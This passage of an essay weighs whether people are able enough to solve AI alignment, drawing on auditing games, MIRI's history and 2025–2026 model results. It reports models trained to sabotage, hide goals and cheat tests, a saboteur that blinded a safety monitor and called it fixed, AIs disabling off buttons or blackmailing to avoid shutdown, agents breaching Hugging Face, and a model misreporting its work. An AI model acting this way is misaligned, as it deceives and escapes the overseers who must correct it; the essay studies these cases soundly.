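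Kosoy doubts that it carries over fully. A reader can check a formal proof one line at a time without grasping the whole. With an informal argument about how a complicated system will behave, the reader may have to learn a new way of thinking before being able to judge any part of it. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. However long they studied it, they wouldn't have understood why cold air would come out, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

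Checking a solution is usually easy because people can try it, or because a formal rule settles the answer, as with multiplication. For alignment, the decisive trial is the first critical try itself. Before then, researchers have to rely on indirect checks, some of which are much easier than others. Testing for a particular suspected flaw may well be easy. Establishing that a system has no serious flaw is harder, because the checkers must first think of what might be wrong, which is a kind of invention.

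### What auditors found when they searched for planted flaws

Researchers have begun to measure how well people can tell a working solution from a failing one. In an auditing game, one team trains an AI model to have a secret fault, and other people try to discover it without being told what it is. For the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score a model's answers, and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the goal.

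That is an impressive result for people examining a system trained to mislead them, and it counts against any claim that humans are helpless at this. But four teams are a tiny sample, and people can't play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first time.

Anthropic got round this by having AI agents play instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which partly show what happens inside a network. Working alone, the agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. The interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates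 may overstate its ability.

Researchers told a different agent which behaviour to look for and asked it to build a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap between 88% and 13% is what we would expect if checking for a known flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one.

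In January 2026, Anthropic ran another game with a human auditor, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and say which models were saboteurs.

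Bowman classified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company above 97%. Some of the evidence was blatant. When the automated agent asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, the model stopped the crashes by making the monitor detect nothing, then reported that it was fixed. Even so, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations, many of which showed signs of more general, erratic misalignment. Bowman found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

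Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that they made this easy by not training the saboteurs to hide from an audit. They expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, and warn that a model might behave well whenever it noticed it was being audited.

The sample is also far too small to establish the sort of reliability in the illustrative example. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs will catch three out of three about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that auditors pass fewer than one bad model in 400, an experimenter would need them to catch roughly 1,200 in a row.

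*AuditBench* is a step towards numbers of that size. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It got ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

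With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58% overall, and in 87% when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, the agent succeeded 22% of the time on average, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points, and most tools made the agent do worse.

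The investigations often went wrong after the agent had already found good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test results. An interpretability tool gave the agent a strong hint by revealing internal activity related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the agent read summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation and mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to verify whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. So Christiano's general rule held up, but it was less useful than it sounds because auditing consists largely of coming up with hypotheses.

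These numbers measure the performance of a small AI model, and human experts or a stronger agent might do much better. It is more worrying that tools that worked well on some models did not help on others that differed only in their training. Nobody knows which of the 56 models, if any, a future superintelligence would most resemble.

### What a planted flaw can show

Planted flaws are useful because the experimenters know the right answer, which nobody does for a real model. If auditors miss a planted flaw, that is a clear warning about their methods. If they find it, they have evidence that their methods work on flaws of that type, in models of roughly that strength. The games also let researchers compare tools and discard those that don't help. This is the kind of learning before the critical try that Christiano had in mind.

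However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a fault from the main training might be spread more widely. Their agent was also told that each model had a hidden behaviour. In a real audit, a long search that finds nothing might mean there is nothing to find. Anthropic has itself asked, "Did our audit catch everything?" Tests with planted flaws can't answer that, because experimenters can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of.

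Researchers also can't give a weak model a real opportunity to take over the world. They can train it to say it wants one, or place it in a convincing imitation, and the results may be informative. But if a system's behaviour would change only when it was sure it could take over, no experiment on a system that couldn't take over would reveal this. The auditing games therefore don't refute Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano, though they also don't show that such systems will exist.

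An audit can also mislead if developers use it to correct the model. If they retrain the model until auditors find nothing, they may have removed the fault or taught the model to hide it better. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes this point about any detector of bad intentions. Keeping some tests out of training reduces the danger, provided the model can't recognise them.

All these experiments test whether auditors can find a fault in a finished model. Yudkowsky's complaint about the recognition function is about whether a field can tell which of its methods will still work on systems stronger than any it has tested. Researchers could test that more directly by writing down, before each new generation of models, which alignment methods they expect to keep working, and then checking how often they were right. In 2022, Christiano asked Yudkowsky for predictions that would show whether his intuitions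 were better than other people's, and offered to answer the same questions himself.

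## Does slow conceptual progress show a lack of ability?

Yudkowsky and Soares formed a low opinion of the field from its slow conceptual progress, long before anyone ran auditing games. Conceptual progress means new understanding of what the alignment problem is and what a solution must look like, rather than better results on today's models. MIRI, which they lead, had worked on alignment for about twenty years when they advised humanity to become smarter before attempting it. They thought very little of that work would help with a superintelligence. Slow progress could come from a lack of ability, but able researchers would also make slow progress if there were few of them or if they started from the wrong concepts.

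### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In 2017 MIRI began a set of projects that it mostly kept secret. It hoped to find an alternative to the usual way of training a network, one that would let people understand and align AI from the start. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

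Soares was unsure why. He thought MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly to finish before AGI arrived. He still had some hope for the theory, and a few of his colleagues stayed to try to rescue the project. So one of the people who knew the project best did not conclude at the time that its researchers weren't clever enough, although that could explain bad execution.

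Because MIRI published little of this work, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas needed more time or a stronger team would have dropped them within six months. Its public work that year seemed to go better. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, which models reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of the year. Both are conceptual progress, but they concern the foundations of reasoning and don't provide a way to align a particular system.

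Four years later, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the wider field.

### The shutdown problem

One of MIRI's failures, a public one, was on the problem of how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. This is easy with an ordinary appliance but hard with a machine that makes plans, because the switch affects whether those plans succeed.

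Suppose an AI runs a factory and gets 10 points for finishing the day's order. There is a 20% chance that the owner will press the off button first, in which case the AI gets nothing. Its expected score is therefore 8 points if it leaves the button alone. Disabling the button raises that to 10, so the AI disables it.

The designers might try to fix this by giving the AI points for shutting down when told to. If they give it 12, it will prefer being shut down to finishing the order, so it will press the button itself or frighten the owner into pressing it. If they give it exactly 10, it scores the same either way and has no reason to interfere.

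The AI also has no reason to keep the button working. If cutting the button's wire saves electricity worth a hundredth of a point, cutting it is the better plan, because it scores 10.01 instead of 10. If the AI builds a second AI to help in the factory, it has no reason to give the helper an off button. It plans as though nobody will press the button, because a press no longer makes a difference to its score. The designers could add points for keeping the button working, but then the AI might stop the owner from replacing the button with a better one.

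MIRI wanted a formula for an agent that would shut down when told to, neither prevent nor provoke the order, keep the shutdown mechanism intact, pass it on to anything it built, and otherwise do its job. Researchers call the general property corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it. MIRI did not find the formula, and Yudkowsky came to regard the approach as unworkable.

This looks like a real shortage of insight, because the problem can be stated on one page and nobody needed a bigger computer or more data to solve it. But MIRI's researchers were looking for a formula to govern an ideal planner, and today's developers don't write a formula for an AI's goals. They train a network, which might learn to accept being shut down as a habit, much as footballers stop at the whistle without working out whether stopping helps them. Such a habit might not last once the network became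 a much better planner, and the formula would have guarded against that. So MIRI's failure leaves open whether people can build an AI that accepts being shut down, but nobody has a proof that one will.

### Work that avoids the hard part

MIRI thinks that most other alignment researchers don't attempt problems of this kind. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said the field mostly worked on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties", or on approaches that assume those difficulties away.

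Soares thinks the central difficulty is what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI's abilities to become much more general at some point, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it won't carry over as well and much of it will break. He went through a range of research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem, and mentioned some he found promising.

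Christiano disagrees with MIRI about a lot but accepts part of this description. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because people drift towards the easiest work, and that relatively few researchers focus on the problems most important for human survival.

However, a field that has not attempted a problem has not shown that it can't solve it. Soares seems to have agreed before MIRI published its 2024 update. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that a big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody was working on the challenges he considered central. Many people assumed he was pessimistic because he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, which he called "flatly false". This is surprising, given that he later advised humanity to enhance its intelligence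 first. It suggests that, at least then, he blamed the field's choice of problems more than the technical difficulty of alignment.

Yudkowsky could answer that choosing the wrong problems is itself a failure of ability, because a field that was good at recognizing good work would notice. That is fair to say of researchers who tried to work on the central problems and misjudged which they were, but less so of those who knew and took an easier project because it came with a salary. To tell these apart, we would have to look at people who deliberately worked on the central problems for years. MIRI's own researchers are the clearest example, so the case for lack of ability depends heavily on one small institute.

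### Few people and little money

Christiano thinks a sample of this kind is weak evidence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that Yudkowsky bases his confidence about the difficulty of alignment largely on his own attempts, when society as a whole has hardly tried. He considers MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility "not much evidence" that corrigibility can't work. He adds that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

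The effort was small. A rough and generous estimate from 2023 put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. OpenAI had about 400 people at the time, with around seven on its team for aligning systems smarter than humans. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, while CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs about €1.2 billion a year. The field has grown since, but these figures describe the period in which Yudkowsky and Soares reached their conclusion.

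Christiano also points out that researchers in other fields usually choose problems that seem just out of reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, and nobody made sure it could be solved. This makes comparisons with other sciences unfair to alignment researchers. Physics seems to progress quickly partly because physicists can set aside questions they can't answer.

His remark about MIRI could still support the weaker version of the ability claim for one small team. If MIRI couldn't solve the ordinary problems of an ordinary science, its staff may well have been too few or not able enough. But the team's failure would then be very little evidence about what the best physicists or mathematicians could do.

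MIRI's response to the shortage of researchers is that new recruits mostly join work that avoids the hard part. Yudkowsky similarly predicted that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise. This is a good reason not to expect progress in proportion to the number of researchers. But nobody has tried having a few hundred very able people work directly on the central problems, so we don't know what would happen if they did. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that the risk to human survival from misaligned AI is "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will and heavy investment could reduce it to 7%.

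### Wrong concepts

In the replies to MIRI's 2024 update, the reader who compared alignment to the search for the ether added that conceptual progress often doesn't look steady from the outside. Somebody seems to be doing "some weird thing over there" until they publish, and then everyone else understands. The reader's examples were Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Newton's year of work on gravity, calculus and optics, and Einstein's work in 1905. A physicist looking at the ether problem in 1904 would have seen decades of failure by brilliant people, and might have concluded that humans weren't clever enough to solve it.

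The reader worried that MIRI was so sure of its own way of thinking that it mistook the failure of its approach for the failure of all approaches. If so, recruiting more people who think like MIRI would do little good.

MIRI partly agrees. In its 2020 update, it wrote that research often gets stuck because people are "using the wrong lenses", and it considered housing a more varied set of projects. In its 2024 update, it wrote that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, but it had lost hope that one would come in time. MIRI's researchers expected AGI to arrive in about the ten years that the reader hoped for, so even a breakthrough on that schedule might be too late. MIRI's objection is therefore about the deadline, and it would apply however able the researchers were.

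The examples of sudden success are also selective. People remember 1905 because Einstein succeeded, and they rarely remember the years when a field stayed stuck. These examples show that a long record of failure can end abruptly, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slow progress has only three possible explanations, all equally likely at the start. If researchers lack the ability, the chance of slow progress is 95%. If too few people have tried, it is 80%, because a small group sometimes gets lucky. If the field has the wrong concepts, it is 70%, because somebody might suddenly replace them.

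Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after we see the evidence. We multiply each explanation's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if it were true, then divide by the sum of these products for all three. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The probability of a lack of ability becomes 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8 + 0.7), or about 39%.

Suppose several hundred very able people with varied backgrounds work on the central problems for ten years and also fail. Say the chance of this is 90% if humans lack the ability, 50% if the field's concepts are wrong, and 20% if the problem just needed more people. The last column of the table shows the resulting probability of each explanation.

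| Explanation | At the start | After slow progress | After a large, varied effort also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little ability | 33% | 39% | 63% |
| Too few people | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| Wrong concepts | 33% | 29% | 26% |

Slow progress alone barely helps us tell the three explanations apart, because we would expect it under any of them. The results of the large effort would distinguish them quite well, but no one has made that effort.

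Most of the twenty slow years add little evidence of a lack of ability beyond the first, because a field that was too small or had the wrong concepts in one year was probably in the same state the next. Treating even ten slow years as independent tests would raise the probability of a lack of ability to about 82%, which overstates the evidence.

The explanations for slow progress can also be true together, and someone who starts with a strong reason to believe one of them will get a different answer. Yudkowsky has other reasons to doubt researchers' ability, chiefly his argument about overconfident experts. The calculation shows only that slow progress adds little to those reasons.

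### Is the problem easier than MIRI thinks?

MIRI's critics also question whether the slow progress matters. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), alignment researcher Quintin Pope put the chance of doom at about 5% and argued that developers could align AI using roughly the methods they already had. If he is right, the deep theory that MIRI failed to find may be unnecessary.

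Pope objects first to the comparison with human evolution, which MIRI uses to argue that training produces the wrong goals. Evolution selected genes, which set up the brain's way of learning. It had almost no direct influence over what a person then learned to value, and each generation had to learn afresh. Developers, by contrast, directly adjust the part of a network that stores what it has learned. Modern people like ice cream because eating it rewarded them, and a learner repeats what brings rewards. Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because they often don't know exactly what their reward measures favour.

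He also rejects Yudkowsky's advice to think like a computer security expert. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. Alignment researchers have no such opponent unless they have already failed and built a hostile AI. Pope therefore thinks a technique that produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution.

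Yudkowsky would presumably welcome 99%, since he would settle for far less. The disagreement is about whether anyone could know the figure before the first critical try. Pope expects existing alignment techniques to mostly keep working as AI advances, as they have in the past, with some ordinary engineering to adapt them. Soares predicts that this pattern will end in what he calls a "sharp left turn".

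Pope is most persuasive when he discusses the cynical veterans whom Yudkowsky wants researchers to imitate. Many veterans of learning theory had good theoretical reasons to expect very large neural networks to memorise their training data and learn nothing general from it. They were wrong, which shows that pessimists can have the wrong concepts too.

Pope's view has the advantage of being partly testable now. If he is right, developers should be able to keep improving the alignment of their models as they adopt new training methods.

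### How researchers judged progress in 2025 and early 2026

For most of 2025 the evidence supported Pope's view, though not at first. Companies had begun to train models with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the early results made him nervous. One model often cheated on programming tests, another often lied, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down permanently. He wrote a worried internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

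Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to lure a model into misbehaving while another AI scores the result. By this measure, the Claude models released in September and November 2025 were a good deal better aligned than those released in May. Simple remedies, adding some training examples and adjusting the rewards, reduced the kind of misbehaviour that included blackmail to almost nothing, and it stayed there. Leike, who is judging his own company's models, calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

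He also reports a failure more relevant to conceptual progress. His researchers spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear right answer to check against. One example is deciding which research ideas are worth pursuing. The researchers made little progress and don't really know why. In one respect, this is better evidence for the ability claim than MIRI's record, because a lack of money or computers is unlikely to explain a failure at Anthropic. But it is only one year of work by one team.

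Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, but he says researchers are still doing it "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Nobody yet knows how to align a system whose work people can't follow. He doesn't expect people to have to solve that problem unaided, and hopes to hand it to AI systems that are about as good at research as humans.

Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who now works at Anthropic, reached a similar judgement in November 2025 but was more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he describes current models as pretty well aligned, but this doesn't reassure him. Researchers have found models that pretend to share their developers' goals, but these models wrote out their reasoning where people could read it. In early 2024 he had listed three ways that training might produce dangerous goals. In the first,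 a model becomes misaligned just by learning to predict text, and he had since lowered his estimate of the chance that this leads to catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%. He remained most concerned about training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a company, which rewards gathering money and influence. In 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20–25%, and companies had not yet done enough of this training to test that estimate.

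Hubinger uses a scale devised by Chris Olah, on which alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine, flying to the Moon, or settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. He thinks there is little evidence to rule out the Moon level, and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. People without enhanced brains flew to the Moon, though with great effort and expense. So someone can think that alignment is extremely hard and the field is far from ready without accepting the stronger version of the ability claim.

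One commenter on Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed that the evidence so far shows so little, arguing that developers have now seen how general AI actually turns out and that intelligence "doesn't always look like ruthless optimization". Others were more optimistic still. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

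Garriga-Alonso is optimistic partly because of a change that alignment theorists did not bring about. In 2019, leading AI scientists were debating whether a machine could learn human values, because the most impressive systems then learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Companies later began training models on huge quantities of human writing, and the models came to understand human values fairly well. The change in technology made a problem that had looked deep much smaller, which supports the suspicion that the field had the wrong concepts, though a model can understand people's values without sharing them.

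*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, was more cautious. It said that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement had not kept up with the rising stakes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Evidence from the second half of 2026 was less favorable to the optimists. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the incident in an essay on 6 September. The agents had respected the limit on manipulating people, but they went against the spirit of their training by ignoring other limits.

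Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also reported improvement, with OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he conceded that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, or how a system will behave in situations unlike those in its training, and he doubted that they could develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Although he heads research at a company with enormous resources, his view here is close to MIRI's complaint about missing concepts. Pope had expected existing techniques to keep working, but Pachocki reported that one of OpenAI's main safeguards, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, was becoming less reliable as models improved.

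Three weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted in Mint, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had become worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

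Jain described a trade-off between two of OpenAI's goals, keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what the company calls laziness, but training a model to persist may also teach it to continue when it should stop.

This was a setback for anyone who expected each model to be better aligned than the last, since the next version regressed. It is weaker evidence that researchers lack ability, because OpenAI's staff understood what honest reporting is and found the fault in time with ordinary tests. The company lost a product launch and could try again. It has since published test results for GPT-6.2 and describes its methods in *How we measure alignment*. It acknowledges there that its tests stand in for situations it can't test, and that how well their results carry over is an open question. A recent comparison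 was mildly encouraging, because models that did better in one such test also tended to do better in real use.

### From present models to superintelligence

Yudkowsky's argument is about faults that nobody sees until it is too late, and neither the successes of 2025 nor the failures of 2026 come close to that case. When Anthropic trained blackmail out of Claude, people could read what the model did, try a remedy and check the result. The success shows that researchers are good at correcting faults they can see. Yudkowsky never denied this, so it should lower his confidence only a little. Anyone who expected today's methods to fail even on today's models should lose more confidence.

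A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update warned that if MIRI kept telling the public that alignment is hard, and the next few years brought apparent progress, MIRI might lose credibility whether or not the progress was real. Another replied that MIRI should say what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if real progress turned out to be easy.

Failures with present models give more reason to doubt current methods. If a company struggles to keep a model honest from one version to the next, even though its staff can read the model's output and try as often as they like, it is hard to be confident that the same methods will work on a system nobody can understand. But these failures don't show why the methods fall short. Commercial pressure, haste or a missing theory could cause them even if the researchers were very able.

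MIRI's public warnings no longer depend on that distinction. In *The Problem*, MIRI expected extinction if anyone built superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, repeated the warning in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* in November 2026. Both warnings are about the state of knowledge, and neither mentions the researchers' ability.

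Christiano has become more alarmed as well. In 2022 he thought people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. According to the introduction to the lectures, none of the available fixes can be relied on yet. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

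## Would a von Neumann be enough, and why is there none in the field?

If alignment has progressed slowly because too few able people have tried, the obvious remedy is to hire the most able people alive. The usual example of such ability is John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who died in 1957. He gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical foundation, co-founded game theory, worked on the atomic bomb, and described a design that most computers still follow. People measure others against him because he did important work in several subjects, some of which barely existed when he started working on them.

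People often confuse two claims about von Neumann, which roughly match the weaker and stronger versions of the ability claim. The first is that the field has failed to attract anyone of his ability. The second is that even someone of his ability would fall short. Yudkowsky and Soares imply the second in If Anyone Builds It when they ask for people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann. If the first claim is true, nobody of von Neumann's ability has tried alignment and failed, so the second claim needs other support.

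### How many such people are there?

There is no reliable test score for von Neumann, but five standard deviations above average is a reasonable stand-in. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and on most IQ tests it is 15 points. If intelligence follows a normal curve, a world of eight billion would contain this many people at or above each level.

| Standard deviations above average | IQ | How rare | People alive |
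|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | Probably none |

So there may be about 2,300 people alive who are at least five standard deviations above the mean. Many of them are children or retired, and others never had much schooling.

The field could easily lack a von Neumann just because it is small, even if nothing about it deters such people. Suppose the 300 or so full-time technical AI safety researchers of 2023 were a random draw from the most able 1 in 1,000 people. The chance that at least one of them was five or more standard deviations above average would be about 8%. If they were drawn from the most able 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 58%.

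These figures are much less reliable than they look, because tests don't measure accurately so far from the average. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews studies of gifted children who took the SAT, a university entrance exam, years early so that it would be hard enough for them. Some of those in the top 1 in 10,000 still got the maximum score before they were 13, and someone at five standard deviations is about 350 times rarer than that. The normal curve is also only an assumption this far from the average, and the estimate depends heavily on where we place von Neumann. At 4.5 standard deviations he would have about 27,000 living equals, and at 5.5 about 150.

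Nobody can be sure that the field has no von Neumann. We know how able von Neumann was because he proved theorems that other mathematicians could check. Someone equally gifted who went into alignment at 22 might have produced nothing that would let outsiders recognize their ability.

### Attempts to recruit leading mathematicians

People most often suggest hiring Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Offering him $10 million to work on alignment for a year began as a joke on alignment researchers' forums, but some people came to mean it. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up" wanting to work on the problem. But Yudkowsky's advisers had all told him that money can't get people of that calibre to work on something that doesn't interest them, and he said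 MIRI had already found this true of university professors. One reader wondered whether anybody had asked Tao, or whether MIRI had concluded that he wasn't interested because he hadn't got in touch.

In June 2022 a forum user posted a draft email to Tao and gave readers until the 23rd to talk him out of sending it. Readers found the draft pushy. It described alignment as urgent but included no technical problem for Tao to think about, and some readers feared that a stream of such messages would make him less willing to listen. The user held back after hearing that someone with a better chance of success planned to contact Tao. Another reader later asked what had happened and found no report of a result in the discussion.

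Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company DeepMind, had a similar idea. He said on the company's podcast that when AI came close to a dangerous level, developers should perhaps stop improving it while the world's best minds analysed it. He compared this group to the Avengers, Marvel's superhero team. He had already raised the subject with Tao, but hadn't told him the full plan. The plan's weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing the right moment and on the mathematicians then learning a new subject quickly.

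Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed that a prestigious institution offer people such as Fields medallists and Nobel laureates perhaps $5 million each for a year's work on alignment. The institution would first invite them and their families to a two-week retreat, then make the year-long offer only to those who became interested. It could also pay universities that objected to losing a professor. Colbourn wrote most of this between November 2021 and November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's foundation had been a major source of money for the field. He had approached people and organisations privately, but nobody would take the scheme on. By the time he published it, he thought a worldwide moratorium on AGI development was more urgent.

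Some evidence goes against the advisers' view that money doesn't work. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has recruited four Fields medallists, and the mathematician Abhinav Kumar left a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a hedge fund. Von Neumann sometimes did contract work for very large fees. However, Colbourn acknowledges that the medallists at Huawei kept working on subjects close to their own, whereas he would ask them to make a much bigger change.

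The closest thing to a success is Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist. Early in 2022 he wrote that he would need an absorbing enough technical problem before he spent time on alignment. Some readers of his blog then asked him what it would take, Jan Leike (then at OpenAI) made him a serious offer, and Aaronson agreed to spend a year working on alignment there. This suggests that nobody had asked him properly before, but it doesn't show that someone new to the subject would accept, since Aaronson had known about it for years.

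The lack of well-defined problems may be a bigger obstacle than pay. Someone at MIRI reportedly pointed out that AI safety had few good mathematical questions that a newcomer could start on, and that money alone probably wouldn't make mathematicians change focus. But the field wants a genius largely to find the right questions.

Readers also asked why it should be Tao. A commenter on *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* wrote that they heard the proposal several times a year and had never seen a better reason than "he's famous for being very smart." Others suggested Maxim Kontsevich, who had said at a panel in 2014 that AI might match human mathematicians within his lifetime and that working on it might be immoral. Someone who knew Kontsevich was considering approaching him.

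### Why Yudkowsky doubts that hiring them would work

In item 40 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can just pay "$5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" and expect great alignment work. A legible genius is someone who has proven exceptional talent through results that others can easily check, as in mathematics. He gives three reasons. Such people may do worse without quick feedback on their ideas. They chose a field where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it elsewhere. And they probably lack whatever makes a good alignment researcher, because hardly anybody has it.

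The point about feedback is plausible, since a mathematician can find out whether a proof works and an alignment theorist often can't find out whether an idea does. But in one of the discussions about Tao, a commenter replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous for opening up new areas of thought, so their talent goes beyond solving well-defined problems. The other person thought alignment needed a different ability, building a mental picture of an unfamiliar subject and predicting from it, which forecasting might test better. After some argument he accepted that mathematical genius might be closely related to this ability, but he still doubted that people could easily switch after a career in pure mathematics.

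The point about their choice of field is weaker, because it is about motives more than ability. A teenager who chose mathematics in 1990 could not have chosen alignment instead, because the field didn't exist. The choice is stronger evidence if the person has since heard the arguments about AI and decided to stay in mathematics.

Whether rarity matters depends on how strongly the missing ability correlates with other kinds of brilliance. If 1 person in 10,000 has it and great mathematicians are no likelier to have it than anyone else, hiring 100 of them at $5 million each would cost $500 million and give a 1% chance of finding even one person with the ability. If 1 great mathematician in 20 has it, the chance would be 99%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Yudkowsky accepts that there is some connection, conceding that very talented people are likelier than "a random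 bloke off the street" to make important contributions, especially if they are still in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read in the subject.

He also objects that neither the geniuses nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad without him. Colbourn's scheme is vulnerable to this objection because leading alignment researchers would choose their "dream team", and if they can't recognise good work, they will choose badly. Colbourn would also leave the recruits largely unsupervised, arguing that they are cleverer than anyone who might supervise them. He admits that they might produce clever but irrelevant research that everyone feels obliged to take seriously, or might be drawn into making AI more powerful.

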